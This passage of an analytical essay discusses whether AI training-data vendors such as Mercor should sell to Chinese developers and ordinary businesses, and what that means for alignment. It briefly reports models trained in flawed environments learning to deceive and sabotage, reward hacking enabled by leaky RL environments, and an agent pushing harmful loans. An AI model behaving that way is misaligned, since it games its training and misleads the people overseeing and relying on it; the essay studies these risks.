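Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and find more customers there, including Chinese model developers (The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). Foody has confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients but says they bring in less than 1% of revenue, according to Kulikova's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), a Russian summary of a Forbes article. At the run rate estimated for October, that would be less than $30 million a year. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) put China's share of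 an unnamed American vendor's second-quarter revenue at about 2%.

Selling to Alibaba would make Mercor less dependent on American developers, but it would not help Mercor meet its 2030 forecast, because Alibaba makes foundation models too. It could also anger existing customers. Founders of Micro1 and Scale have criticised Mercor's Chinese sales, and Foody has had to deny helping Chinese companies copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These sales are less than 1% of Mercor's revenue, so such a large risk would make sense only if Mercor expects them to grow a lot.

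A vendor with Chinese customers may also lose its government contracts. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says vendors must stop working for China if they want contracts with the US government (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the government could use existing law to stop sales to Chinese customers altogether. A vendor might therefore have to choose between the Pentagon and Alibaba when replacing Google's orders.

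### Whether new customers would bring vendors closer to alignment

A vendor with more customers could more easily refuse one. If five model makers together supplied a third of Mercor's revenue, each would account for about 7% on average instead of 18%. Mercor could then afford to lose one over a matter of principle, though it might not want to.

The work might also include more alignment in the broad sense, because a bank wants an agent that follows its approval rules, protects customers' data and asks for help when it isn't sure. But other people learn nothing about alignment from a private test for one bank. The bank's wishes may also conflict with its customers' interests, since an agent can follow a sales policy perfectly and still talk people into loans they can't afford.

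Ordinary businesses are also less able than leading developers to notice when training goes wrong. Anthropic found that a model trained in environments with loopholes could learn to deceive and sabotage, but it had a research team looking for such behaviour. A retailer that trained an open model on a few thousand tasks might check only whether the model did its job. The vendor's care would matter more to such a customer, because carelessness could do more harm.

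Better environments might improve safety at Chinese developers. The main developers probably have only five to ten people each working on alignment and harm reduction, according to *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026). CMLKevin and Sun say that unreliable environments from Chinese vendors encourage reward hacking. They report that the code's version history leaked information in two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model. They are seeking donations to audit such environments, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but anyone can inspect the ones Xiaomi released.

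If American vendors sell environments with fewer loopholes, Chinese models trained in them may learn fewer bad habits, and would also become better at programming. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous uses, but did not establish that vendors had sold any to China.

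Business customers could change what vendors gain from testing models. A developer buys a test to find out what training data it needs, while a bank buys one to find out which agent it can trust. A vendor working for banks could therefore earn money by showing that a well-known model ignores approval rules. For now, though, Mercor might earn $2 million from a bank while risking $360 million in orders from a developer.
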